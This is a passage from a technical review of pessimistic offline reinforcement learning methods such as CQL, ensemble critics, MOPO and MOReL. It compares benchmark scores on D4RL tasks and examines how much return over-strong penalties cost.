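The adjustable version did better than a fixed $\alpha$ of 5, especially in the AntMaze tasks. On one medium maze it reached the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 21% for the fixed version. On two datasets for a large maze, it succeeded in 15% and 14% of attempts, compared with 2% and 5%. Most differences on the locomotion tasks were modest. The largest listed gain, on hopper-medium-replay, is overstated. The paper lists an increase in return from 1,002.8 to 1,866.1, but 1,866.1 is the return for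 a different dataset, hopper-medium. Elsewhere the paper gives 1,563.2 for hopper-medium-replay, which is still well above 1,002.8.

Kumar and colleagues chose these settings by checking the predicted Q-values of recorded state-action pairs, without test runs in the environment. Avoiding test runs is an advantage in an offline setting, and the check detects Q-values that diverge upward or downward. It doesn't detect an overly conservative policy when the Q-values look plausible.

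### The original results

The 2020 experiments compared CQL with BEAR, with two variants of BRAC and with behavioural cloning, using four random seeds. Nine of the eighteen locomotion datasets came from a single policy each. On those, CQL beat the best of BEAR and BRAC four times, mostly by small margins. The other nine combine the behaviour of several policies, and CQL led the constraint methods on all of them:

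| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | Best of BEAR and BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 38.4 | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 11.8 | 25.3 | 48.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 11.3 | 10.8 | 26.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 35.8 | 51.7 | 62.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 11.3 | 10.8 | 98.7 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 1.3 | 30.2 | 92.5 |
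| hopper-random-expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| walker2d-random-expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |

The paper calls the medium-replay sets "mixed". Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that most constraint methods have to fit a model of the behaviour policy, which is hard when the data come from several sources. CQL needs only the recorded actions.

The size of the gains is less certain than the pattern. Kumar and colleagues took the competing scores from the D4RL paper without retuning those methods, although BRAC's experiments had shown how much tuning matters. A competing score of 4.0 on hopper-medium-expert, where plain imitation gets 111.9, suggests that the method was set up badly for the data. All the competing scores for walker2d-medium-replay are also identical to those for walker2d-medium-expert, so at least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

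CQL's lead was clearest in the mazes, where an agent has to stitch paths together. It scored 61.2 and 53.7 on the two medium AntMaze datasets and about 15 on the two large ones. The other methods scored 0 on all four, except for BEAR's 8.0 on one medium dataset. With human demonstrations on Adroit, the better CQL variant scored 55.8 at twirling a pen, against 34.4 for behavior cloning. But on a larger pen dataset, built partly by imitating the demonstrations, cloning scored 56.9 and CQL 40.3.

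The Atari results fit the idea that pessimism matters most when data are scarce. With 1% of the recorded play, CQL outscored two Q-learning methods that had no penalty on all five games, and its Q*bert score was 36 times the higher of their two scores. With 10%, CQL scored highest on three of the five games.

### Predicted and actual values

Kumar and colleagues also measured directly whether CQL's values are lower bounds. For three Hopper datasets, they subtracted the discounted return that the learned policy really earned from the value its critic predicted, so a negative number means underestimation:

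| Method | hopper-medium-expert | hopper-medium-replay | hopper-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, log-sum-exp form | −43.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| CQL, Equation 1 | −151.4 | −22.9 | −156.7 |
| BEAR | 65.9 | 1,399.5 | 4.3 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |

CQL's return of about 3,630 on hopper-medium-expert is 3.6 per step if episodes run for 1,000 steps, or a discounted return of roughly 360 with $\gamma = 0.99$. By this estimate, the log-sum-exp form undervalued the policy by about 12%, and Equation 1 by about 42%.

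The last two rows come from *ensembles*, groups of separately initialised critics of which the agent uses the lowest estimate. Taking the minimum is a form of pessimism, but it did little here. Every ensemble overestimated hugely, because the critics extrapolate in similar ways and so even the lowest estimate is too high. Adding critics generally reduced the overestimate, but on hopper-medium it was 438 million with four critics and 1.1 trillion with ten.

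Equation 1 also produced lower returns on some datasets where its values were much too low. Leaving out the raised term cut the return from 1,866 to 1,028 on hopper-medium and from 1,563 to 865 on hopper-medium-replay. On hopper-medium-expert, leaving it out made almost no difference to the return (3,628 and 3,610), even though Equation 1 underestimated values by 151.

In the table formulas, for the same $\mu$, Equation 1 differs from Equation 2 only by a constant $\alpha$ subtracted at every step. If episodes never end, this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so low values can be harmless. But a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the subtraction lowers the estimated value of a long episode more than that of a short one. With a large enough $\alpha$, falling early has a higher estimated value than continuing to hop. This may explain part of the lost return, along with effects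 of the neural network that the formulas leave out.

A small difference between predicted and actual value is no evidence that the policy is good. The difference is measured on the learned policy, which has already moved towards the data, where the penalty is small. In the two-action problem, the critic's underestimate shrinks from 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.05$ to 0.0045 at $\alpha = 5$, while the reward the agent gives up grows from 0 to 0.891.

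## Penalties based on estimated uncertainty

CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, not on how uncertain its value estimate is. Other methods penalise uncertainty directly, using a substitute for the theory's uncertainty quantifier. A common substitute is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained on the same data. Their predictions are close together where the data are sufficient to determine the value and further apart where they are not, so the spread can serve as the penalty.

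### The lowest of N critics

Suppose five critics estimate the value of each road out of junction B. For the main road, their estimates lie between −10.2 and −9.8. For Mill Lane, which nobody drove, they are −3, −4, −7, −9 and −12. An agent that uses the average would take Mill Lane, at −7, but an agent that uses the lowest estimate, −12, stays on the main road. If the logbook contained many lanes very similar to Mill Lane, the critics' estimates for it would probably be close together, and the agent could then take Mill Lane even though nobody had recorded driving it.

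An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, apply this rule to soft actor-critic, which normally has two critics. Their SAC-N has $N$ of them. Leaving out soft actor-critic's usual bonus for random behaviour, all the critics train towards the same target,

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')$$

and the actor maximises the same minimum. If the critics' values for an action follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

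$$m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.03 for five hundred. $N$ is therefore a penalty weight in disguise, and an expensive one, since fifty times as many critics don't quite double the penalty.

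An and colleagues found that on halfcheetah-medium, the gap between the average and the lowest of ten critics' value estimates was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions throughout training. The table gives some of their scores, averaged over four seeds. These scores are not comparable with those from 2020 because they used a corrected version of the D4RL datasets.

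| Dataset | SAC, 2 critics | CQL, rerun | SAC-N | $N$ | EDAC | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.0 | 10 | 28.4 | 10 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 | 65.9 | 10 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 | 101.6 | 50 |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 | 92.5 | 10 |
| Average of 18 datasets | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | | 85.2 | |

SAC-N has no behaviour constraint and no CQL term, yet it beat CQL by about 11 points on average. But it needed 500 critics on hopper-medium, where it scored only 7.3 with 50. That helps explain why using the lowest estimate from 20 critics worked so poorly on Hopper in the CQL experiments.

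### Why Hopper needed 500 critics

An and colleagues trace the problem to the critics' gradients, which indicate how each critic's value changes as the action changes. Assume that all critics agree on the value of a recorded action $a$. For an action at a small distance $k$ in direction $w$, the variance between them is then about

$$k^2\, w^{\top}\,\text{Var}(\nabla_a Q_j)\, w$$

If the gradients point in nearly the same direction, this is almost zero for some $w$. For example, a car might have two controls, throttle and steering, and two critics whose value estimates both rise with more throttle but differ slightly in how they change with steering. Their estimates stay close however far the throttle moves from the recorded setting, so taking the minimum hardly penalises that move, even if both critics are wrong. Adding critics helps because it raises the chance that one of their gradients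 points in a different direction.

EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes the gradients apart at recorded actions:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\langle \nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big\rangle$$

with each gradient scaled to length 1 and $\eta$ as the weight. On Hopper this cut the ensemble from 200–500 critics to 50. On hopper-medium, EDAC needs 1.8 GB of graphics memory against 5.1 GB for 500 critics, and each step takes less time than one of CQL's. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites the large ensemble as SAC-N's weakness and EDAC as the remedy.

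Pushing the critics' *values* apart does not work. When An and colleagues directly rewarded variance between the values on walker2d-expert, the strongest setting gave a standard deviation of 10.6 on recorded actions and 15.1 on random ones. The critics severely underestimated values, and the return was 368. EDAC had standard deviations of 1.2 and 10.5, and a return of 5,236. A large difference in spread between recorded and unrecorded actions protects the agent, while spread on recorded actions only lowers values that were already right.

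EDAC can be over-conservative too. These are its Hopper scores with 50 critics:

| Dataset | $\eta = 0$ | $\eta = 0.5$ | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 2$ | $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| medium-replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |

A diversification weight of 5 is harmless on expert data but lowers the score by about 80 points on medium-replay data. Any diversification hurts performance on random data, but the agent fails without it on medium and expert data. Combining two kinds of pessimism can also lower the score. When An and colleagues gave CQL 100 critics instead of 2, its hopper-medium score fell from 61.9 to 43.7.

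### Critics that share a pessimistic target

SAC-N and EDAC apply the minimum inside the target, so every critic learns from the same lowered number. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this common design is flawed and can even produce optimism. They compare it with critics that each bootstrap from their own estimate. Both versions end with a *lower confidence bound*, the mean of the critics minus their standard deviation:

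$$Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean}_i\,Q_i(s,a) - \text{std}_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

The difference lies in the targets. With $a' = \pi(s')$,

$$\text{independent:}\quad y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{shared:}\quad y = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{LCB}}(s',a')$$

Their theorem covers infinitely wide neural networks, whose training has an exact formula. Let $C$ be the matrix of weights with which the network carries targets for recorded pairs over to its predictions for the pairs $(s',a')$. Let $e_i$ be the part of critic $i$'s predictions that comes from its random starting weights and that fitting the data does not remove. Repeated backups multiply by $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$, and after many of them the two designs subtract

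$$\text{independent:}\quad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\,e_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared:}\quad B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^2\big]}$$

from the same unpenalised estimate, with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The independent penalty is a root of an average square, so it cannot be negative. The shared penalty can be, because $B$ may contain negative numbers.

Negative weights occur even in fitting a straight line, where lowering the leftmost point raises the line on the right. Suppose the row of $B$ for some pair is $(1, -0.5)$, and the critics' leftover errors have standard deviations of 0.2 for this pair and 1 for another. The shared penalty is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the agent *adds* 0.3 to the value. Lowering the target for the other pair has raised the prediction for this one, and because all critics received the same lowered target, the increase doesn't show up in their spread.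 With independent targets and uncorrelated errors, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.54$.

When the weights are positive, the same formulas imply the opposite failure, which is too much pessimism. Suppose the weights along a long path are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, and the errors at each step are uncorrelated with standard deviation 1. The shared design adds up the standard deviations and subtracts 100, while the independent design lets the errors partly cancel and subtracts about 7. A shared target with a fixed penalty weight can therefore be much too pessimistic in one state and optimistic in another.

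Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated a toy problem with linear critics to check that the bonus isn't peculiar to infinite networks. Each run had five episodes of five steps, with random 30-dimensional states and actions, random rewards, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy under evaluation repeated the previous recorded action in the next state. Out of 1,000 runs, 221 were stable and gave an optimistic bonus to some state-action pairs. They discarded unstable runs before counting, so the share among stable runs may be higher than 22%. Neither share should be expected in real datasets, because 25 records in a 60-dimensional space leave almost everything to extrapolation.

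### Independent critics in the mazes

Their own method, MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), trains each critic on its own target. The actor maximises the mean minus $b$ standard deviations, where $b$ was 4 or 8 in the mazes. An optional CQL-style term has weight $\alpha$. The AntMaze results, with the CQL and IQL scores taken from earlier papers, were:

| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
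|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Each MSG score is an average over five seeds at the best of eight settings for that maze. Selecting the best setting inflates the scores somewhat, but the margins in the large mazes are too wide for this to explain them fully. On large-play, the best setting for 64 critics was $b = 8$ with no CQL term.

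Ghasemipour and colleagues then changed two lines of code to make the critics share a target, set to either the lower confidence bound or the minimum of their estimates. Both versions failed completely in the medium and large mazes, with either 4 or 64 critics. On the locomotion robots with 4 critics, the shared lower bound did worse than a single critic, while the shared minimum matched MSG. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 locomotion datasets, while MSG's held steady.

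This is strong evidence that sharing targets matters, but weaker evidence that optimism is the cause. Low scores don't show whether the values were too high or too low, and a shared minimum over 64 critics could cause either error. An and colleagues also got excellent locomotion scores from shared targets after tuning $N$ for each robot. The agent seems able to succeed despite this flaw on those tasks, but not in the mazes, where values have to propagate across long stitched paths.

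Training with 64 independent critics ran at 0.11 times the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights ran at up to 0.88 times the single-critic speed, but they were unreliable in the mazes and failed at most settings. Ensembles also did not remove the need for other kinds of pessimism, and the CQL term could be necessary on narrow data, such as pure expert demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues believe that critics trained without any bad actions can't predict how bad an unfamiliar one might be.

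### Penalising a learned simulator

Model-based methods estimate uncertainty about the next state and reward instead of about values. They train a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts both, and use its predictions to train the agent. The agent can then learn about states that the dataset doesn't contain, but it may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each simulated reward:

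$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough, the return in the penalised simulator is a lower bound on the real return. The learned policy then loses at most $2\lambda$ times the total $u$ along the optimal policy's path. This bound has the same form as the one for pessimistic value iteration. In practice, MOPO trains seven models, keeps the best five, and sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that those five output with their predictions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee. They recommend raising $\lambda$ if $u$ understates the true error and lowering $\lambda$ if $u$ overstates it.

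The simulated episodes (*rollouts*) start from recorded states and last only 1 or 5 steps on the D4RL tasks. Model errors compound because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, which may be slightly wrong and further from the data. If 5% of steps go badly wrong, 77% of five-step rollouts are free of serious error, compared with fewer than 1% of hundred-step rollouts. The critic's bootstrapped values estimate the return after the last simulated step. Some later methods use long rollouts and drop the penalty.

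MOPO beat MBPO, a very similar agent without the penalty, on 11 of 12 locomotion datasets. The exception was hopper-medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, though MBPO's score varied widely between seeds. Plain imitation scored 111.9 there, so neither agent made good use of the data.

The penalty mattered most when the task required behaviour outside the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO reached 4,017, while the same agent without a penalty averaged −981. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, the penalty made almost no difference (6,406 with it and 6,409 without). Replacing the estimated uncertainty with the model's true error raised that return to 6,984, so some of the loss came from a poor estimate rather than from pessimism itself. Using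 the true error did not improve the return in the jumping task.

Kidambi and colleagues use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty in *MOReL* (2020). MOReL also trains several dynamics models, and it measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, if this distance exceeds the threshold for a state and action, the simulated agent goes to a state called HALT, which it can't leave and which has a negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out the drawback that a policy can't take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. If a detour with three uncertain steps gains 10 and MOPO's penalty is 2 per step, the detour is still worth 4 under MOPO, whereas MOReL ends the episode at the first uncertain step.

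It is unclear how much HALT contributed to MOReL's results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the released code has no HALT state and uses a negative penalty markedly different from the one in the MOReL paper. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a version of HALT, but its absorbing state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward. Whether that is pessimistic depends on the reward scale. The commuter's rewards are all negative, so receiving 0 forever would be as good as arriving instantly.

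*COMBO* (2021) also uses a learned model but does not estimate its uncertainty, because such estimates can be unreliable for deep networks. Instead, it lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs outside the data's support, much as CQL does. The paper proves that the resulting values are less conservative than those of earlier model-free methods. Choosing COMBO's settings without test runs remained an open problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the same kind of reward penalty as MOPO, with a different policy-learning algorithm, to train policies for real robots.

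### One weight for uneven estimates

Yu and colleagues' advice about $\lambda$ works poorly when the uncertainty estimate is too low in some states and too high in others. Suppose the commuter's critics value both Mill Lane and a side street at −4, against −10 for the main road. They are right about the side street, even though their spread there is 3. Their value for Mill Lane is wrong, but their spread is only 1 because they all extrapolate from the same quick lanes. The agent must subtract more than 6 times the spread to rule out Mill Lane but less than 2 times the spread to keep the side street, so no single weight does both. If a cautious user picks 7, the agent takes the main road and loses six minutes a day.

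The room and hallway example had a similar conflict, but here the error estimate is uneven rather than the recorded behaviour. Critics with aligned gradients understate uncertainty in particular directions. MOPO's estimate can overstate it, because a model's predicted standard deviation includes real randomness in the environment as well as uncertainty from limited data. For example, a road whose traffic lights make travel times vary would keep its penalty even after ten thousand entries, although its average time would be known almost exactly. Using disagreement between the models' average predictions avoids this in principle. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this measure did about as well as the predicted standard deviation on D4RL tasks and somewhat worse on the jumping task (3,577 against 4,017).

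### A lower bound from two critics

Most offline agents already have two critics, and Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a lower confidence bound from them at little extra cost:

$$Q_{LB}(s,a) = \frac{Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)}{2} - \beta\,\frac{|Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)|}{2}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the value they use everywhere, this is simply the lower of the two critics. What is new is its use. Instead of subtracting a penalty from the target, they move the action. Starting from the policy's action $\mu$, the auxiliary policy takes a step of limited length in the direction in which the lower bound rises fastest:

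$$\mu_p = \mu + \sqrt{2\sigma}\;\frac{\nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,\mu)}{\lVert\nabla_a Q_{LB}(s,\mu)\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ limits the step and shrinks to zero during training, so the extra caution fades. The agent uses $\mu_p$ in both the critic's target and the actor's update. The step favours actions to which even the lower critic assigns a high value, so it can raise a target as well as lower it.

Two critics give a crude estimate of uncertainty. If their errors are independent and normal, half the difference between them is less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about 11% of the time. Even so, adding the auxiliary policy to TD3+BC raised its average over nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 to 78.1, and over six AntMaze datasets from 27.3 to 70.9. On the two pen-twirling datasets, the combined score rose from 9.9 to 124.6, although the paper's text reports a 14.5% improvement. Two locomotion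 scores fell slightly. Gains were smaller for Diffusion-QL, a stronger method with a more flexible policy, whose AntMaze average rose from 69.6 to 79.7.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate values. On halfcheetah-medium, the average gap between predicted and actual return fell from 132.9 to 17.5, but the score also fell, from 48.3 to 46.4. On the large-play maze, their agent and CQL had almost the same gap (64.3 and 65.8), but their agent scored 65.2 and CQL scored 15.8.

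## How much return is lost when pessimism is too strong

The direct way to measure how much return is lost to pessimism is to vary the penalty weight while holding everything else fixed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that normally has no penalty. The agent learns inside an ensemble of 100 simulators trained on the dataset, and it works well enough without pessimism that the weight can start at zero.

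### A penalty added to an agent built without one

The penalty resembles MOPO's. Each simulated reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{U(s,a)}{\bar U}$$

where $U$ is the standard deviation of the simulators' average predictions and $\bar U$ is the mean of $U$ over the recorded state-action pairs. A weight of 1 therefore takes 1 off the reward for a step of average uncertainty. Hopper's reference expert earns about 3.2 per step over a 1,000-step episode. A weight of 0.04 is barely noticeable there, while a weight of 5 more than cancels the reward for such a step.

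The sweep covers D4RL and NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots whose data come from more deterministic policies and so have narrower coverage. The mean normalised scores are:

| Benchmark | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
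| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, a weight of up to 0.2 does not lower the score on average, and a weight of 5 lowers it by 28%. On NeoRL, the score falls a little with each increase in the weight and is 34% lower at the largest weight. On Adroit, the score drops at the smallest weight and shows no trend at larger ones.

In AntMaze, the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, so a weight of 0.04 lowers the reward for a typical step by only 4%. Yet on the simplest maze, that weight cuts the score from 66.1 to 19, while a weight of 5 gives 28.4. If the score fell only because caution kept the agent close to the data, a higher weight should lower it further. Something else probably contributes, possibly the way Ni and colleagues tuned the agent.

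For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate of the agent's memory network and the share of real data in its training by running the finished policy in the true environment. They made these choices with the penalty weight at 0 and kept them for the whole sweep, so a penalised agent might have done better with other settings. The share of real data matters most here because a high share already limits how far the agent trusts its simulators. They call it a softened regulariser. The "no penalty" column therefore still includes some caution from the real data, whose share was chosen to suit agents trained without a penalty.

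The last two rows also leave out the datasets on which the unpenalised agent scored about zero, where a penalty could hardly have lowered the score. All of this favours a weight of 0, so the sweep probably overstates how much return is lost with a well-tuned penalty. Still, retuning seems unlikely to recover all 23 points lost on D4RL locomotion at a weight of 5.

### Poor data suffer most

The D4RL average hides large differences between datasets. Averaged over the three robots, the scores for each kind of data are:

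| Data | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 31.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| medium-replay | 94.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| medium | 79.7 | 75.4 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| medium-expert | 114.9 | 114.5 | 114.1 | 110.0 | 104.6 |

The heaviest penalty lowers the score by about 80% on random data but only 9% on medium-expert data. When a penalty keeps an agent close to its data, the agent earns roughly what the policies that generated the data earned. The agent can still imitate an expert on medium-expert data, but random data contains no good behaviour. The medium-replay sets contain a lot of poor behaviour from early in training, and on hopper-medium-replay the score drops from 110.6 to 28.8.

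Ni and colleagues report that heavy penalties significantly hurt performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. The clearest exception is NeoRL's low-quality Walker2d dataset, where the score rises from 43.9 without a penalty to 53.2 with a penalty weight of 5.

Better data can also need a penalty. On hopper-medium, the agent scores 54.2 without a penalty, 105.8 with a penalty weight of 0.2, and 64.8 with a weight of 5, so too little pessimism and too much each lower the score by around 40 to 50 points. On hopper-random, a weight of 0.04 nearly doubles the score, from 24.5 to 48.2, though the unpenalised score has a standard deviation of 28.5 across six seeds. With human demonstrations of pen-twirling, the best weight is 1, which raises the score from 20.8 to 35.9.

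Picking the best of the five penalty weights for each D4RL locomotion dataset would raise the mean score from 80.1 to 86.8. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates this gain. Hopper-medium and hopper-random account for 94% of it. On the other ten datasets, no penalty or a very small one scored about as well as any other weight in the sweep.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a two-armed bandit. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays a reward of 1 half the time. The ensemble's estimates disagree about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first, so a large enough penalty makes the agent always pull the first arm, however much the second pays. The unpenalised agent has a memory and tries the second arm at test time before settling on one.

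Suppose the agent uses 10 of its 100 pulls to try the second arm and then always chooses the better one. If the second arm's average reward is 0.3, the agent collects 48, which is 2 less than the penalised agent's 50. If the average is 0.9, it collects 90, which is 40 more. But much of this advantage comes from learning during the test, which a policy without memory can't do. The penalty therefore reduces this agent's return more than it would reduce the return of an ordinary offline agent, which has to commit to one arm in advance.

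### Expert data diluted with random data

In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) kept the penalty fixed and varied the data. They mixed D4RL's random and expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d into datasets of a million transitions, of which 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% were random. They trained conservative Q-learning (CQL) on each dataset for a million updates with four seeds. On both robots, the score fell as the share of random data rose.

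They blame excessive conservatism, which makes the agent follow the majority of its data. CQL's implicit behaviour constraint partly supports this explanation, because it penalises rare actions most. In a state where random and expert actions both occur, if random behaviour almost never produces the expert's action, the penalty for always taking that action is $\alpha$ in the half-and-half mixture and $9\alpha$ in the mixture with 90% random data.

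However, this applies only where the two kinds of data share states. A HalfCheetah at full speed is in states that random flailing rarely reaches, so most of the expert's states probably contain few random actions to compete with. Zhang and colleagues' own clustering points the same way. When they split a 90% random HalfCheetah mixture into two groups by state, action and reward, one group held 95,346 expert transitions and no random ones. (The split used actions and rewards as well as states, so it doesn't prove that the states differ.)

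The decline could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the agent sees less expert data. As the random share goes from 50% to 90%, the number of expert transitions drops from 500,000 to 100,000, and each training batch contains a fifth as many of them, so even an agent without pessimism would have less to learn from. Zhang and colleagues slowed the decline on both robots with a modified CQL, but they changed how often the agent sees rare transitions and loosened the penalty at the same time. On Hopper, the modified version had only a small advantage, and only at 90% random data.

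The experiment therefore shows that CQL performs poorly on diluted data. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from pessimism, since none of the runs on these mixtures varies only the penalty. Random data does not always make CQL fail, as it scored above 90 on all three of Kumar and colleagues' random-expert datasets in 2020.

### Changing the strength of conservative Q-learning

Zhang and colleagues also varied the strength of pessimism more directly. CQL raises the average value of recorded actions, and they multiply that term by $1+\delta$. In a table, the critic then learns

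$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)} - 1 - \delta\right)$$

so a larger $\delta$ makes the values less pessimistic. They tried $\delta$ = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on walker2d-medium-replay and hopper-medium. Small values gave a very conservative agent with poor returns. With large values, the Q-values grew without limit and the return fell towards zero.

With a suitable $\delta$ and the changes in sampling, their agent had higher Q-values than CQL on three datasets, and it also scored higher on all three:

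| Dataset | CQL | Modified CQL |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 58.0 | 96.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.6 | 65.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 26.7 | 46.2 |

Part of the improvement may come from an accidental bonus for not falling over, rather than from recovering good actions that CQL's low values had hidden. In the formula above, a constant $\delta$ adds the same amount, $\alpha\delta$, to every recorded action, so it doesn't change their ranking in a single backup. As with CQL's simplest form, a constant per step does matter where a fall can end the episode, as in Hopper and Walker2d, but here it favours long episodes. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and the gains there were only 7.0 points on medium data and 5.3 on medium-replay.

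Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the penalty weight $\alpha$ itself on several Walker2d datasets and found CQL's score very sensitive to it. They cite three earlier papers that report the same. Their own method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but builds its targets from several consecutive recorded steps, which ties the values more closely to the behaviour policy. CPQL's score varied less with $\alpha$ and, unlike CQL's, was still good when $\alpha$ was small. CQL's sensitivity therefore includes failures from too little pessimism as well as too much, so a practitioner can't tell from a low score alone whether to raise or lower $\alpha$.

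Kim and Oh also bound the return that the agent gives up compared with the optimal policy, and one term of the bound grows in proportion to $\alpha$. For a single decision and ordinary one-step targets, the whole bound reduces to

$$2\alpha\; d_{\text{TV}}(\pi^*,\hat\pi)\,\sum_a \frac{\pi^*(a)+\hat\pi(a)}{\hat\pi_b(a)}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $d_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is half the summed difference between two sets of probabilities. In the two-action problem with $\alpha = 5$, the learned policy takes the better action with probability 0.109 instead of 1. The distance is 0.891, the sum is 12.1, and the bound allows a loss of about 108. The actual loss is 0.891. The theorem supports the worry about large $\alpha$ but is no guide to the size of the damage.

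Comparisons between CQL and milder relatives give a rough idea of that size. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced one such method, MCQ, which gives unrecorded actions a target value of their own. Averages over the three locomotion robots, from the scores that Kim and Oh list, are:

| Data | CQL | MCQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 10.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
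| medium | 57.8 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| medium-replay | 72.0 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| medium-expert | 96.4 | 104.3 | 106.5 |
| expert | 100.4 | 104.9 | 108.0 |

MCQ leads CQL by 15 to 20 points on random and medium data and by less than 5 on expert data, much as in the penalty sweep. The true gap is probably smaller, because Kim and Oh got 17.5 when they reran CQL on halfcheetah-random, whereas An and colleagues got 31.3 in a 2021 rerun. CPQL also changes the training targets, so not all of its lead comes from milder pessimism.

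On AntMaze, by contrast, MCQ scored below CQL on five of the six datasets, including medium-diverse (37.5 against 53.7) and large-play (2.5 against 15.8). The MCQ scores are from Kim and Oh's reruns and the CQL scores are the original ones, so the tuning may differ, but nothing in these scores suggests that CQL was too pessimistic in the mazes.

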